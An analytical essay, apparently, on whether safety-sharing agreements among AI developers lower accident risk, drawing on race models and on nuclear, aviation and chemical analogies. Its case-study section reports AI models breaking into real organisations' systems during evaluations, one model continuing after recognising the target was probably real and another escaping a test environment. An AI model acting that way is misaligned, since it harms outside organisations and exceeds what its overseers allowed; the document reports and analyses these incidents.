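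Companies could share all their safety results and still be no safer, as a simplified example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that A, B and C would each pay for six safety studies if they worked alone, because a seventh would cost the company more than it would gain. Now they share all their results, and each study helps all three equally. If each company pays for two studies, all three have the results of six. A seventh would be worth three times as much to the group as to any one member, but nobody pays for it because each company counts only its own benefit. Each member's hazard stays at 0.2. The agreement has saved the companies a good deal of money but prevented no accidents, even though nobody has sped up. Had each kept paying for six different studies, every member would have had the results of eighteen.

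Gal-Or and Ghose (2005), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, reached a more encouraging result. In their model, companies compete for customers who value security, and choose how much security information to share and how much to invest in security technology. In equilibrium, sharing and investment are strategic complements, which means that more of one makes more of the other worthwhile. Sharing is also more valuable when the companies' products are close substitutes. This would seem to favour AI developers, since many customers can switch between their products quite easily.

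Developers that share safety knowledge have a commercial reason to keep investing in safety only to the extent that customers can tell which AI model is safer. Askell and colleagues doubt that they can, because advanced AI systems are too complex for most buyers to judge. After the Hugging Face breach, a large company that gives an AI agent access to its computers may examine safety more closely than a person who wants help with a letter. But even a careful buyer mostly sees the accidents that developers disclose, so developers have a reason to disclose fewer.

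Reluctance to disclose limits incident reporting more than underinvestment does. The Forum warns that sharing loses value quickly if participants fear a regulatory penalty, a legal claim or a competitive disadvantage. These fears have a basis, as OpenAI found when California sued it. An employee who reports a near miss to a competitor may create evidence for a future lawsuit, while the benefit goes mostly to other companies.

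### One tester's mistake at four developers

In the summer of 2026 several developers discovered that they had hired the same company and made much the same mistake. On 21 July OpenAI published an account of how its models had broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic then reviewed its own hacking tests, starting on 23 July, and its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives the results. In six of the 141,006 test runs reviewed, Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations.

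Irregular, an outside testing company, had provided the environments for these tests. Anthropic said in its instructions that there was no internet connection, but a configuration error had left one open. The models were looking for information hidden on a fictional company's computers, found real computers instead, and mostly took them for part of the exercise. Anthropic says the earliest of these events happened in April and that neither it nor Irregular knew about the open connection until the July review. It told Irregular on 27 July.

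Meta and Google had the same problem. Reuters (2026) reported that Meta, too, blamed an error by Irregular, and Meta confirmed the incident to Fortune (2026). Google's Gemini broke into three companies' systems in May, according to The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*. OpenAI has also disclosed that its models reached the internet because of an error in Irregular's test environment. In the separate Hugging Face breach, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability.

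| Developer | When its models reached real organisations | When it disclosed or confirmed this |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | From April 2026 | 30 July |
| Meta | Not public | 5 August |
| Google | May 2026 | 18 September |

Irregular says that the breaches at all four developers were part of the same issue and that it told the developers in late July. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) notes that the public still learned of the breaches in stages, with Google's last. The Record found that Irregular's later account of its investigation didn't give the total number of incidents, so there may be more.

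"The same issue" probably refers to the open internet connection. Irregular traced the disclosures to a single evaluation scenario, according to SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, but Anthropic describes a different fictional scenario for each of its three incidents. At Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, however, a fictional target had the same name as a real company or website.

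Some of the steps from flaw to repair were quick. OpenAI's public report prompted Anthropic to check its own tests, and within a week Anthropic had found the fault and told Irregular. Irregular warned the developers before the end of the month, and Semafor reports that it has since cut off all internet access for the models it tests. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had belonged to the Forum's confidential exchange for sixteen months by then, but no public account mentions a warning through it. The Forum doesn't publish what members tell each other, so this is only weak evidence that none was sent. A faulty setting at an outside tester also doesn't clearly fit any of the Forum's three categories.

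Whether earlier sharing could have prevented the repeats can only be inferred, because the companies haven't published their private messages or the exact dates of most of the tests. A promise to share known incidents would probably have changed nothing in April or May, because nobody knew of any. Even the two affected organisations that Anthropic reached first hadn't noticed the intrusions. But Anthropic says that checking the internet connections beforehand, or monitoring the tests as they ran, would have helped to expose the problem sooner. If either company had caught it in April, Irregular could have closed the connection before Google's tests in May, which would probably have prevented Google's three breaches, though not the April event. Nobody can say the same about Meta without knowing the date of its test.

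In that case, Anthropic wouldn't have needed to tell Google, because one call to Irregular would have protected all of Irregular's customers. A shared supplier can be a very good place to fix a shared flaw, but it is also how one company's error came to affect four developers. The earlier addition of hazards assumed that accidents were independent, which these plainly were not. SC Media's commentary suggests that testers should be able to trace which past runs used a faulty configuration, so that every customer can find out whether the error affected it.

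Google knew about the breaches in late July and confirmed them publicly seven weeks later, after a report in *The Wall Street Journal*. It had told the three affected companies and the authorities. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that Google thought its safety checks had worked as intended, so no public announcement was needed. The delay probably caused no further accidents at the four developers, since Irregular had already warned them. Developers elsewhere could read Anthropic's account from 30 July.

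But Google was withholding useful evidence about how a model behaves when it meets a real target. Google says that Gemini stopped in all three cases. Of Anthropic's three models, the oldest recognised that it was probably attacking a real system and carried on, another persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation, and the newest stopped. Anthropic warns against concluding much from three uncontrolled incidents. Google's three cases could have roughly doubled the evidence, and other developers would have liked to know whether Gemini stopped because of something in its training that they could copy.

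### Nuclear operators

In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. The operators misread the signs and cut back the emergency cooling water, but they caught the mistake in time. Eighteen months later, the same kind of valve failed at Three Mile Island. The operators there, whom nobody had properly warned, made the same mistake, and the core partly melted.

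By the end of 1979 the power companies had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). It analyses incidents and sends the lessons to every plant. Its inspection teams, which include staff from other power companies, visit each plant roughly every two years and grade it. INPO shares the grades with the chief executives but not the public, and the industry's insurer considers them when setting premiums. In 2010 James Ellis, then INPO's president, told the presidential commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill that a typical plant had about seven automatic emergency shutdowns a year in the early 1980s and now had none.

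That is a very large improvement, but the figures come from INPO's own president and only compare before with after. The government regulator also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and operators gained decades of experience, so the figures don't show how much of the improvement was due to INPO. *Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994) describes how INPO repeatedly criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, to little effect. In 1987, the regulator shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. Pressure from INPO helped to force out the company's senior managers only after the shutdown.

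Like nuclear operators, AI developers fear that one company's disaster will ruin the others, but competition makes it harder for them to share safety knowledge. Most American power companies in the 1980s were local monopolies with regulated prices, so a plant in Ohio lost no customers by helping one in Pennsylvania. Later experience somewhat weakens this concern about competition. When about half of American reactors passed to companies that sold power in competitive markets, Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, found that safety didn't deteriorate and improved on some measures. But those companies were still selling identical electricity from existing reactors, whereas AI developers race to build more powerful models every few months, and their main rivals would be the other members of a sharing agreement.

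### Airlines

Airlines compete for the same passengers, which makes them a closer match for AI developers. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team, founded in 1997, brings together American airlines, manufacturers, labour groups and government agencies. Its analysts work out what chain of events led to each past accident or incident and estimate how much each possible remedy would reduce the risk. The members then agree on the most promising remedies, carry them out and check the results. The team aimed to cut the risk of death in American commercial aviation by 80% in ten years, and the Federal Aviation Administration reports that it fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008.

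The same agency credits new aircraft, regulations and "other activities" along with the team, so 83% is an upper limit on what sharing could have achieved. There was no comparison group of airlines that flew without the remedies. Even so, the team's work very likely made some difference, since members chose remedies for known causes of crashes and could see whether the airlines adopted them.

Aviation has several advantages that AI developers lack. Independent investigators examine serious crashes and publish the causes, so an airline can't keep the most important lessons to itself. Many airlines fly the same types of aircraft, so a fix that works on one aircraft usually works on others. The regulator belongs to the team and can make effective fixes mandatory. AI models change much faster than aircraft, so a lesson about one model may be out of date before a competitor can apply it. The Irregular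 case resembles aviation more closely than most AI accidents would, because four developers were using the same equipment.

### Chemical companies

After a gas leak in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, the American chemical industry faced demands for stricter regulation. Its trade association introduced the Responsible Care programme, which required members to adopt codes of conduct on matters such as pollution, plant safety and emergency planning. In its early years the programme had no outside inspections and no real penalties for ignoring the codes.

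*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program, with other chemical companies, using public records of toxic emissions from 1987 to 1996. It weighted the chemicals by toxicity and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same line of business. Members did not outperform non-members and, if anything, reduced their relative emissions more slowly. Companies with worse records were also more likely to join, which fits the suspicion that some wanted the reputation of membership without the expense of improving.

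The Responsible Care evidence is the best of the three because it has a comparison group, and it is discouraging. When members face no consequences for ignoring their promises, membership is a poor indicator of a company's conduct. Much the same would be true of an AI developer that joins an exchange and never reports anything. But Responsible Care mostly set standards of conduct, and exchanging technical knowledge was only a part of it, so it is a better guide to documents like the White House Accord than to the exchange of a specific flaw and its repair.

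King and Lenox also measured emissions rather than accidents, and the programme looks much better on accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents*, estimated that membership reduced the likelihood of accidents at a plant by more than two-thirds. Because companies chose whether to join, the estimate relies on a statistical correction, which makes the exact size of the effect less certain. One plausible reason for the difference is that an explosion destroys the company's own plant, while people living nearby bear most of the harm from its emissions. If that is right, AI developers will make the best use of each other's warnings about failures that would hurt them, such as an agent deleting its own developer's data. They may be slower to act on warnings about agents that break into other people's computers.

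## How developers may spend added safety on speed

If A, B and C receive the warnings and fix the flaws, each month of development becomes less dangerous. A developer that skips a round of testing then takes a smaller risk than before for the same head start, so the speed offset can arise even if no developer is reckless.

### Seat belts and racing cars

Economists have argued for half a century about the same effect in cars. American regulations of 1966 made seat belts and other safety devices compulsory, and Peltzman (1975), in *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, found signs that drivers had since begun to take more risks. He estimated that the rules caused more accidents but milder ones, so that about as many drivers died as before, according to Peltzman and Strong's interview *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects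 of automobile safety regulation"*, describes the claim a little differently, saying that extra deaths among people outside the cars offset the lives saved inside them.

Later estimates of the effect vary widely. *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (Garbacz, 1985) re-estimated the original model with better data and found little or no offset. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) found some offset, but much less than the safety gained from the devices. *Buckle-Up or Slow-Down?* (Chirinko and Harper, 1992) suggested that the offset was large but couldn't estimate it precisely. Peltzman now calls his study "a primitive piece of work" and says that his critics accept the theory but dispute the size of the offset.

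Racing drivers gain much more from driving faster than ordinary drivers, who save only a few minutes. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation*, a study of Formula One, estimates that the safety changes of 1963 to 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average. Drivers responded more strongly to changes that helped them survive a crash.

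Formula One may be a better comparison than ordinary driving because AI developers are also in a race, but developers can hardly measure their own accident risk, whereas a racing driver can feel how a car handles. The evidence from cars is consistent with drivers offsetting almost any share of a safety gain, from none to all of it. There don't seem to be any comparable estimates for AI developers, only theoretical models.

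### What a month of delay is worth

Gan's model follows several laboratories from the point where AI can automate the engineering of AI systems to the point where it surpasses human scientists in every field. Capability, F, runs from 0 to 1 between those points. At any moment, the hazard from a laboratory's system is

λ = [h(F) + k(F) × Ḟ] × e^(−S).

Here h(F) is the danger that accumulates each month a model of capability F is in use. Ḟ is how fast capability rises, and k(F) is the danger that each step up in capability adds because nobody yet knows how the stronger model will behave. S is the laboratory's stock of safety knowledge. A year of safety research at the normal rate adds about 1.03 to S, which multiplies the hazard at every later level of capability by e^(−1.03), or about 0.36. The cumulative hazard H is the total of λ over the whole period.

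The laboratories compete for a commercial prize, and an early arrival improves the odds of winning it. If laboratory n arrives in month T_n, its chance of winning is

p_n = e^(−κT_n) / Σ e^(−κT_m),

where the sum runs over all the laboratories, m, including n itself. The number κ describes how much a head start matters. If κ were 0, the prize would be a lottery, and if κ were very large, the first to arrive would almost certainly win. Gan uses 0.075, which gives a laboratory that is a year ahead of two level rivals a 55% chance of the prize, where it would have had one third without the lead.

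Now suppose that one of N laboratories considers arriving a month later. V is the amount by which H would fall if all of them took another month. A single laboratory runs only one of the N systems, so its own delay lowers H by only V/N. The delay also costs it something. It must wait a month longer for everything it hopes to earn, which costs it r, the monthly discount rate. Its chance of the prize falls too, at a cost of κ(N − 1)π/N, where π is the prize's share of everything the laboratories together stand to own at the end. The laboratory keeps slowing down until V/N equals the sum of these two costs. Multiplying by N gives Gan's condition for a race:

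V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

The right-hand side is the "hurdle", the reduction in hazard needed for a racing laboratory to wait another month. Gan assumes three laboratories, a discount rate of 0.25% a month and a prize worth half of the total. The hurdle is then 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3% a month, so a laboratory will wait only if a month's delay by everyone would lower H by at least 0.083. With a common rule on speed, the hurdle would be r, or 0.25%, because delaying every laboratory would not change any laboratory's odds and the industry would count the whole reduction in hazard.

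Safety doesn't appear anywhere in the hurdle, so a safety-sharing agreement would change only V.

### Better safety research, faster laboratories

In Gan's model, a safety-sharing agreement most closely resembles a rise in the "safety yield", the amount of knowledge that a month of safety research adds. The match is imperfect because each laboratory in the model learns alone, but an agreement that works should have much the same effect on its members.

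| Safety yield | Risk if speed stays the same | Computing power that goes into capability research | Risk after laboratories speed up | Part of the gain lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 75.0% | 50.0% | 75.0% | |
| 1.25 times | 63.0% | 61.3% | 66.1% | 26% |
| 1.5 times | 51.1% | 78.1% | 59.1% | 34% |
| Twice | 31.6% | 95.0% | 44.0% | 29% |

When the yield rises by a quarter, less danger remains for a delay to remove, so V falls below the hurdle and the laboratories speed up until V returns to it. They have to speed up quite a lot because V changes slowly with speed. Gan's sensitivity checks imply that V is 8.3% when half of all computing power goes into research and only 8.9% when three quarters does.

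However, extra computing power has diminishing returns. Raising the research share from 50.0% to 61.3% shortens the whole period only from 18 months to about 17, according to Gan's formula for arrival dates. That one month accounts for the rise in risk from 63.0% to 66.1%.

With twice the yield, the laboratories would go even faster, but they already spend 95% of their computing power on capability research and the other 5% on safety. That leaves nothing for customers, and a real company couldn't neglect them for long because they pay for the chips. Gan leaves customer revenue out of the laboratories' goals, which probably exaggerates how far they would speed up. The model also fixes the share of computing power that goes to safety. If members of an agreement let others do the safety research, as the public-goods argument suggests they might, they would lose some of the gain that way too.

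Speeding up can be reasonable, because safer development leaves less reason to delay its benefits. Even laboratories under a common rule would go slightly faster if the yield were 1.25 times as high, and their risk would still fall, from 5.8% to 4.9%.

Better safety research can also slow laboratories down. At three quarters of the baseline yield, laboratories learn so little from a month of waiting that V never reaches the hurdle. They run at full speed, with 95% of their computing power in capability research, and the risk is 89.1%. Raising the yield to the baseline lowers the capability share to 50% and the risk to 75.0%. Had the laboratories stayed at full speed, the risk would have fallen only to 81.4%. The speed offset is negative in this range because waiting has become worthwhile. Whether an agreement would speed up or slow down real developers therefore depends partly on how good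 their safety research already is, which nobody knows in Gan's units.

### The White House Accord in the model

Gan applies the model to the White House Accord by supposing that its audits push every laboratory to spend more on safety. If the safety share of computing power rises from 5% to 10%, the risk falls from 75.0% to 67.5%. If it rises to 25%, the risk falls to 53.6%, and the laboratories put all of the remaining 75% into capability research. The paper's formulas imply that the risk would fall to about 46% if speed didn't change, though Gan doesn't give this figure. The added speed would therefore cancel about a quarter of the reduction in risk, much as it does when the yield rises.

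With the same 25% safety share and a common rule on speed, the risk would be only 4.1%. Gan concludes that the accord will not slow the race, because each company gains as much from speeding up as before. Turning the accord's four layers of controls into law would make them binding, but each company could still choose its own speed.

The conclusion is reasonable, but it follows almost directly from the model's assumption that an audit can only change how much safety research a company does or how productive it is. A real auditor might find a fault that delays a release, and a board committee might refuse to approve one, although nothing in the accord obliges them to. Gan acknowledges that the model doesn't measure how well such oversight works. The accord could still be useful. A fall from 75.0% to 53.6% would be a very good result for a voluntary promise, if the companies really did devote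 five times as much of their computing power to safety.

Gan's 75% and 18 months are illustrative figures from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts about AI. In surveys, AI researchers give much lower probabilities of catastrophe, with medians of 5% to 10%. Nobody has measured κ, and Gan chose its value so that the laboratories in the model would put half of their computing power into research. If the full-speed risk is 25%, V at full speed is only 1.7% a month, and Gan doesn't report how much of a safety gain the laboratories would then lose. If the takeoff lasts less than about 13 months, no value of κ makes the laboratories choose a 50% share for research.

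The model also has no blocs or foreign rivals. Every laboratory competes with every other, and all of them get the better safety research at once. The model can suggest how A, B and C might respond to their own agreement, but it has no developer left out of the agreement, like D.

### When a safer technology is more dangerous

In Gan's results, developers give back only part of a safety gain. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) describes how they could end up less safe than they were before the gain. In its model, two states compete to be the first to use a risky technology, such as an AI weapon. Each can use the most powerful version it can build, use a weaker version that it understands better, or wait and learn more. The powerful version is more likely to win the contest but also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both sides.

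In one of their examples the two states are only mildly hostile, and one of them is ahead. The weaker version causes a disaster 5% of the time. What the states do depends on how dangerous the powerful version is:

- Above about 20%, neither of them uses it.
- Between about 17% and 20%, they use it only if the state that is behind catches up.
- Below about 17%, both use it at every stage.

So if researchers cut the danger of the powerful version from 21% to 16%, the overall risk of a disaster goes up, because nobody was using that version before the improvement. Further improvements below 17% do reduce the risk, because the states are already as bold as they can be. These are also the best cases, since Stafford and colleagues report the least dangerous outcome whenever their model allows several.

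Bitter enemies always face at least as much overall risk as milder rivals, but they are often using the most dangerous version already, so making it safer is more likely to help. Milder rivals hold back more, and a small safety improvement can be just enough to tempt them to use a more dangerous version. Losing to a competitor is presumably less terrible for an AI company than losing a strategic contest is for a state, so members of a safety-sharing agreement are closer to the milder rivals, for whom small improvements are more likely to backfire.

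Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes wait to share a safety result until it is good enough to reduce the danger substantially. Waiting may make sense when a developer has kept a model off the market because it is too dangerous, since a partial repair might lead to its release. Waiting looks like a bad idea for incident reports, because every week of delay gives another developer time to repeat the accident. A developer already running agents with a dangerous flaw is very unlikely to start doing something new because it hears about the repair.

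### When fear of disaster slows the race

If danger holds developers back, reducing it could end their restraint. Fudenberg and Koh work out when this happens for two firms that can each develop at any speed from zero to a maximum. Safety advances at a steady speed g, a fraction of that maximum. There is no risk while the leading firm's capability is at or below the level safety has reached. Above that level, a disaster that would ruin both firms can happen at any time.

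The firms may race at full speed forever or "pace", which means keeping level with safety. The outcome depends on the hazard they would face in a race, how strongly a firm's own capability raises its profit (α), and how strongly its rival's capability lowers that profit (β).

- If the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race, and permanent pacing can't last.
- If it lies between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, they may race or pace, depending on what each expects of the other.
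- If it is above (1 − g)α, pacing can last, and racing regardless of what the rival does is no longer an equilibrium.

A safety-sharing agreement could push the firms in either direction. Suppose that α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, as in one of Fudenberg and Koh's illustrations, and that the hazard is a constant 0.9 whenever capability is ahead of safety.

| | Hazard in a race | Boundaries | Outcome |
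|---|---|---|---|
| Before the agreement | 0.9 | 0.5 and 1.0 | Racing or pacing |
| Sharing halves the hazard | 0.45 | 0.5 and 1.0 | Racing |
| Sharing raises g to 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 and 0.2 | Pacing |

If the firms were pacing before the agreement, they faced no risk. After the agreement halves the hazard, they race and face a risk of 0.45. But if sharing instead makes safety advance nearly as fast as the firms could go, pacing slows their growth very little and becomes the more attractive choice. Knowledge that makes an existing AI model less likely to fail mostly lowers the hazard, while research that lets developers safely build a stronger one sooner mostly raises g. Most agreements would probably do some of both, and the model doesn't determine which effect would be larger.

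Pacing is also harder to sustain when firms can hide their progress. A firm that secretly accelerates builds a lead before its rival notices, and it keeps that lead even if the rival then races too. In the middle range of hazard, pacing lasts only if the delay between developing a model and revealing it is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh mention placing outside evaluators within the companies as one way to shorten this delay. Members of a sharing agreement could do something similar by testing one another's unreleased models, although OpenAI and Anthropic tested only models that were already released.

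Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that fear of a shared disaster doesn't slow the race at all. In that model the winner takes practically everything, and a catastrophe ruins both players whichever of them causes it. Waiting doesn't protect a player from the other's mistakes, so the harm from a catastrophe cancels out of the decision whether to deploy. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can both keep earning money while they pace, which gives them something to protect. The disagreement is therefore largely about how much second place is worth. If Tan is right, players have no reason to speed up when the potential catastrophe gets smaller, because its size doesn't affect their decisions.

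### How large an offset would cancel the gain

Suppose A, B and C in the earlier example lose 30% of their safety gain by speeding up. Each member's hazard then rises from 0.1 to 0.13, and the total hazard rises from 0.7 to 0.79.

| | A | B | C | D | Total H | Accident probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 63.2% |
| Members share, nobody reacts | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 50.3% |
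| Members lose 30% of the gain | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.4 | 0.79 | 54.6% |

The agreement still lowers the probability of an accident by almost nine percentage points. The 30% loss comes from the middle of Gan's range and is slightly too high here, because Gan measures the loss in percentage points of probability. Measured in cumulative hazard, the same results give a loss of 20% to 27%.

For the offset to exceed the gain, speeding up would have to raise each member's hazard from 0.1 to more than 0.2. Gan's laboratories couldn't double their hazard this way because they are already going so fast. Increasing the share of computing power they use for research from 50% to the maximum of 95% raises their cumulative hazard by about a fifth at the baseline yield, and by about half at twice that yield.

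Developers that are holding back have much more room to speed up. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that A, B and C have each built a model too dangerous to release. Each has a hazard of 0.05 while it withholds its model and would have a hazard of 0.3 if it released it. D's hazard is still 0.4, so the total is 0.55 and the probability of an accident is 42.3%. The members then share a repair that halves the hazard of release to 0.15, and all three release their models. The total rises to 0.85 and the probability to 57.3%. A limit on speed or a fixed standard for release could prevent this increase.

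The offset can also exceed the gain if members think they are safer than they are. Suppose a shared test seems to halve each member's original hazard of 0.2 but lowers it only to 0.18. The members speed up as much as they would have after a true halving, and the extra speed multiplies each member's hazard by 1.3, to 0.234. The probability of an accident among the four then rises from 63.2% to 66.8%.

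Finally, developers may respond to the danger to themselves even when an accident would harm other people, like those outside the cars in Robertson's account of Peltzman. Suppose the members share a backup system that lets a company recover quickly when an agent deletes its data. Each member may then feel able to give its agents more freedom, but the backup would not help a stranger whose computer one of those agents broke into.

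## How competition moves to outsiders and rival groups

So far D's hazard has stayed at 0.4 whatever A, B and C did, but their agreement could change it in two main ways. If the members slow down, D may cut its own testing to try to catch up. The members may also begin to act as a single competitor. D might then look for allies, which would turn a race among four companies into a race between two groups.

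Sharing safety findings leads to either of these only if something else happens first, such as a limit on speed or a decision to share profits. Members that only share findings haven't promised to slow down, and they may well speed up. They also still compete with each other for the same customers, so D still has three rivals.

### When rivals get safer but not slower

In Gan's model, D wouldn't react if the members became safer without changing speed. D's future depends on the probability that no other laboratory causes a catastrophe, multiplied by the probability that D doesn't cause one itself. Safer members raise the first probability, which makes D's future more valuable by the same proportion at every speed D might choose, so D's best speed doesn't change.

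This calculation leaves out customers. If D loses sales because the members' products are safer, it could try to win customers back by making its own agent safer, which would lower its hazard, or by releasing a stronger one early, which would probably raise it. The effect is likely to be small as long as most buyers can't tell which product is safer.

### Leakage

Climate economists have studied a similar problem for decades. When a group of countries burns less coal and oil, fuel gets cheaper and countries outside the group may burn more of it, which economists call carbon leakage. Outsiders may also cut their own emissions less because the group's cuts have already reduced the damage. Hoel (1991) showed in *Global environmental problems* that when one country cuts its emissions alone, the world's emissions fall by less than that country's cut, or even rise.

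Computing power is probably the closest thing in AI to cheap fuel. D could buy more chips for less if A, B and C needed fewer, but sharing safety findings doesn't reduce the number they need. Even a limit on speed might not free any chips, because a laboratory that slows down in Gan's model keeps its chips and uses them to serve customers. The other half of the comparison is also fairly weak. A country that sees others cutting emissions has less to gain from its own cuts, whereas D in Gan's model has as much reason to be careful as before.

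A unilateral cut can also encourage other countries to do more. If they think the country making the cut understands the damage better than they do, they may conclude the damage is worse than they thought. The leading AI developers know most about the newest systems, so if one of them shelved a valuable model as too dangerous, D might take the danger more seriously. Joining a safety exchange is a much weaker signal because a developer gives up so little by joining.

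### If one laboratory slows down

Gan also works out what happens when one of three racing laboratories cuts its capability research and the other two respond freely. All three start at the baseline research share of 50%, where the risk of catastrophe is 75%.

| Research share of the restrained laboratory | Rivals' research share | Risk if only one holds back | Risk if all three do | Restrained laboratory's chance of the prize |
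|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | about 19% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | about 14% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | about 1% |

The last column follows from the formulas for arrival dates and winning odds in Gan's paper, but the paper does not include it. In the bottom row, one laboratory nearly stops. Its rivals slow down too, from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls by 18 points, only 27% of the reduction if the same limit bound all three. The laboratory also gives up nearly all of its one-in-three chance of the prize, so it has a strong reason not to adopt the limit alone.

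When one laboratory drops out of contention, the other two slow down and become slightly more careful. Each now has roughly a one-half chance of the prize instead of one third. Because the contest is closer, a month's lead wins about an eighth more of the prize. But each laboratory also has about a quarter more to lose in a catastrophe, which outweighs the added incentive to race.

This balance depends on the ratio of the prize, Π, to B, the value each laboratory keeps whether or not it wins. If one of N laboratories slows down slightly, the others slow down when Π/B is greater than N(N − 2) and speed up when it is smaller. With two laboratories the threshold is 0, so the rival always slows down. With three it is 3, the value Gan uses for Π/B, so at that value a very small slowdown by one laboratory has no effect on the others. With four it is 8. Restraint is therefore more likely to make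 competitors speed up when there are many of them and the prize is small relative to B.

When this condition holds, laboratories would speed up with a rival as well as slow down with one. So if A, B and C use their added safety to move faster and the prize is large enough, D may speed up too, spreading the speed offset beyond the group.

A second model gives more reason for optimism about restraint. UChicago Harris (2026) reports that when one company convincingly commits to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. The commitment has to be convincing because a company can easily announce that it is being careful and then train its next model as fast as before.

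Fudenberg and Koh are less optimistic about rivals that lag behind. In their pacing equilibrium, a company that is strictly behind always races, while the leader builds a lead of a chosen size and then stops until either safety or its rival catches up. The laggard's racing adds no danger until it takes the lead, because the risk in their model comes only from the company in front. That assumption may be right for a loss of control that only the most advanced system could cause, but it doesn't fit accidents such as the break-ins of 2026, which involved older models as well as new ones.

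### The argument that restraint helps China

The most common objection in the United States to slowing AI development is that China wouldn't slow down. President Trump has written "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and insisted that America is ahead of China and will stay ahead (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*). The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argued that if America alone stopped developing superintelligence, it would "hand an enormous advantage to China". It cited Alibaba, a Chinese company whose chief executive had announced a roadmap to superintelligence and more than $53 billion of investment.

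Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, quote this argument and then test it with a model of two states, one of them ahead. Each state either races, with a 15% risk of catastrophe, or pauses. What they do depends on the size of the lead, how much the winner gains, how bad a catastrophe would be, and how sure they are that anyone can build superintelligence at all. There are four possible situations:

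- **Safe Harmony.** Both states fear a catastrophe so much that they pause.
- **Trust.** Each state prefers to pause if the other does, but worries that the other will race.
- **Subversion.** The leader pauses because it expects to win anyway, and the laggard races because it sees a small chance to overtake.
- **Preemption.** Both race, which is most likely when they are nearly level.

The think tank's argument is correct in Subversion and Preemption, where a rival would take advantage of an American pause. It fails in Safe Harmony, and it fails in Trust if China could see that America had stopped. Roussel and colleagues think that governments are moving towards the more cooperative situations as the danger becomes better known, but their evidence is mostly surveys and open letters, which governments can ignore.

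Rendall and colleagues reply that racing has its own dangers even for a country that wants to win, because America might lose, the race might lead to war, or both countries might lose control of what they build. They also don't think China is set on racing to superintelligence yet. If they are right, an American sprint to beat China could push China into racing.

Amodei's September essay called for slowing down so that safety research and institutions could catch up, but it also recognizes the objection. Gan cites the essay for a commercial version of it, that a laboratory which slows its research may lose its lead to a rival. So the case for pacing doesn't assume that rivals will be generous. According to Fudenberg and Koh, more than 1,300 computer scientists signed a letter asking the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools that pacing would need. An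 agreement that also covered Chinese developers would answer most of the objection, but it would be much harder to reach than one among companies in California.

The two sides are partly arguing about different questions, since the objection is about who leads and accident risk is about whether anyone causes a disaster. In the bottom row of Gan's results, both sides would be right, because the restrained laboratory loses almost all chance of winning to its rivals, yet the risk of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. A critic could fairly answer that Gan's laboratories are all equally careful, and that the result would look worse if the rivals who gained were careless.

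In any case, the objection applies to an agreement to slow down. Someone who wants to use it against safety sharing has to show that sharing slows the members, and if anything it probably does the reverse. (China might also learn something useful from what the members share, but that would be diffusion and not displacement.)

### From four contestants to two

Suppose the members do become a bloc, and D forms another with its own allies. With fewer competitors, the race should be less intense, and Gan's results support this. The hurdle below is the reduction in cumulative hazard needed for a racing laboratory to wait another month.

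| Contestants | Hurdle per month | Research share | Length of the takeoff | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 50% | 18.0 months | 75% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

These differences come entirely from the laboratories' incentives, because Gan holds the industry's total hazard at any given speed constant regardless of the number of laboratories. If each extra laboratory instead adds its own hazard, individual laboratories don't necessarily race harder as their number grows, but total risk still rises in every case Gan calculates.

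Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a similar conclusion about companies that divide their resources between speed and safety. When the same resources are spread over more companies, a larger share goes into speed. Above a critical number of companies, they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could match people at a wide range of mental work, even though each expects building it to leave them worse off. According to UChicago Harris, Dziuda's explanation is that a company would suffer from a rival's catastrophe anyway, so it may as well take part and hope to win. Giving each company more resources can make the outcome safer when the number of companies is below the critical number, but makes it more dangerous when the number is above it.

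So two blocs ought to be safer than four companies, as long as everything else stays the same. It may not. A contest between blocs could depend more on who arrives first, which would mean a larger κ in Gan's model. The formula for the hurdle shows how much larger it would need to be. With Π = 3B it becomes

hurdle = Nr + 3κ(N − 1)/(N + 3).

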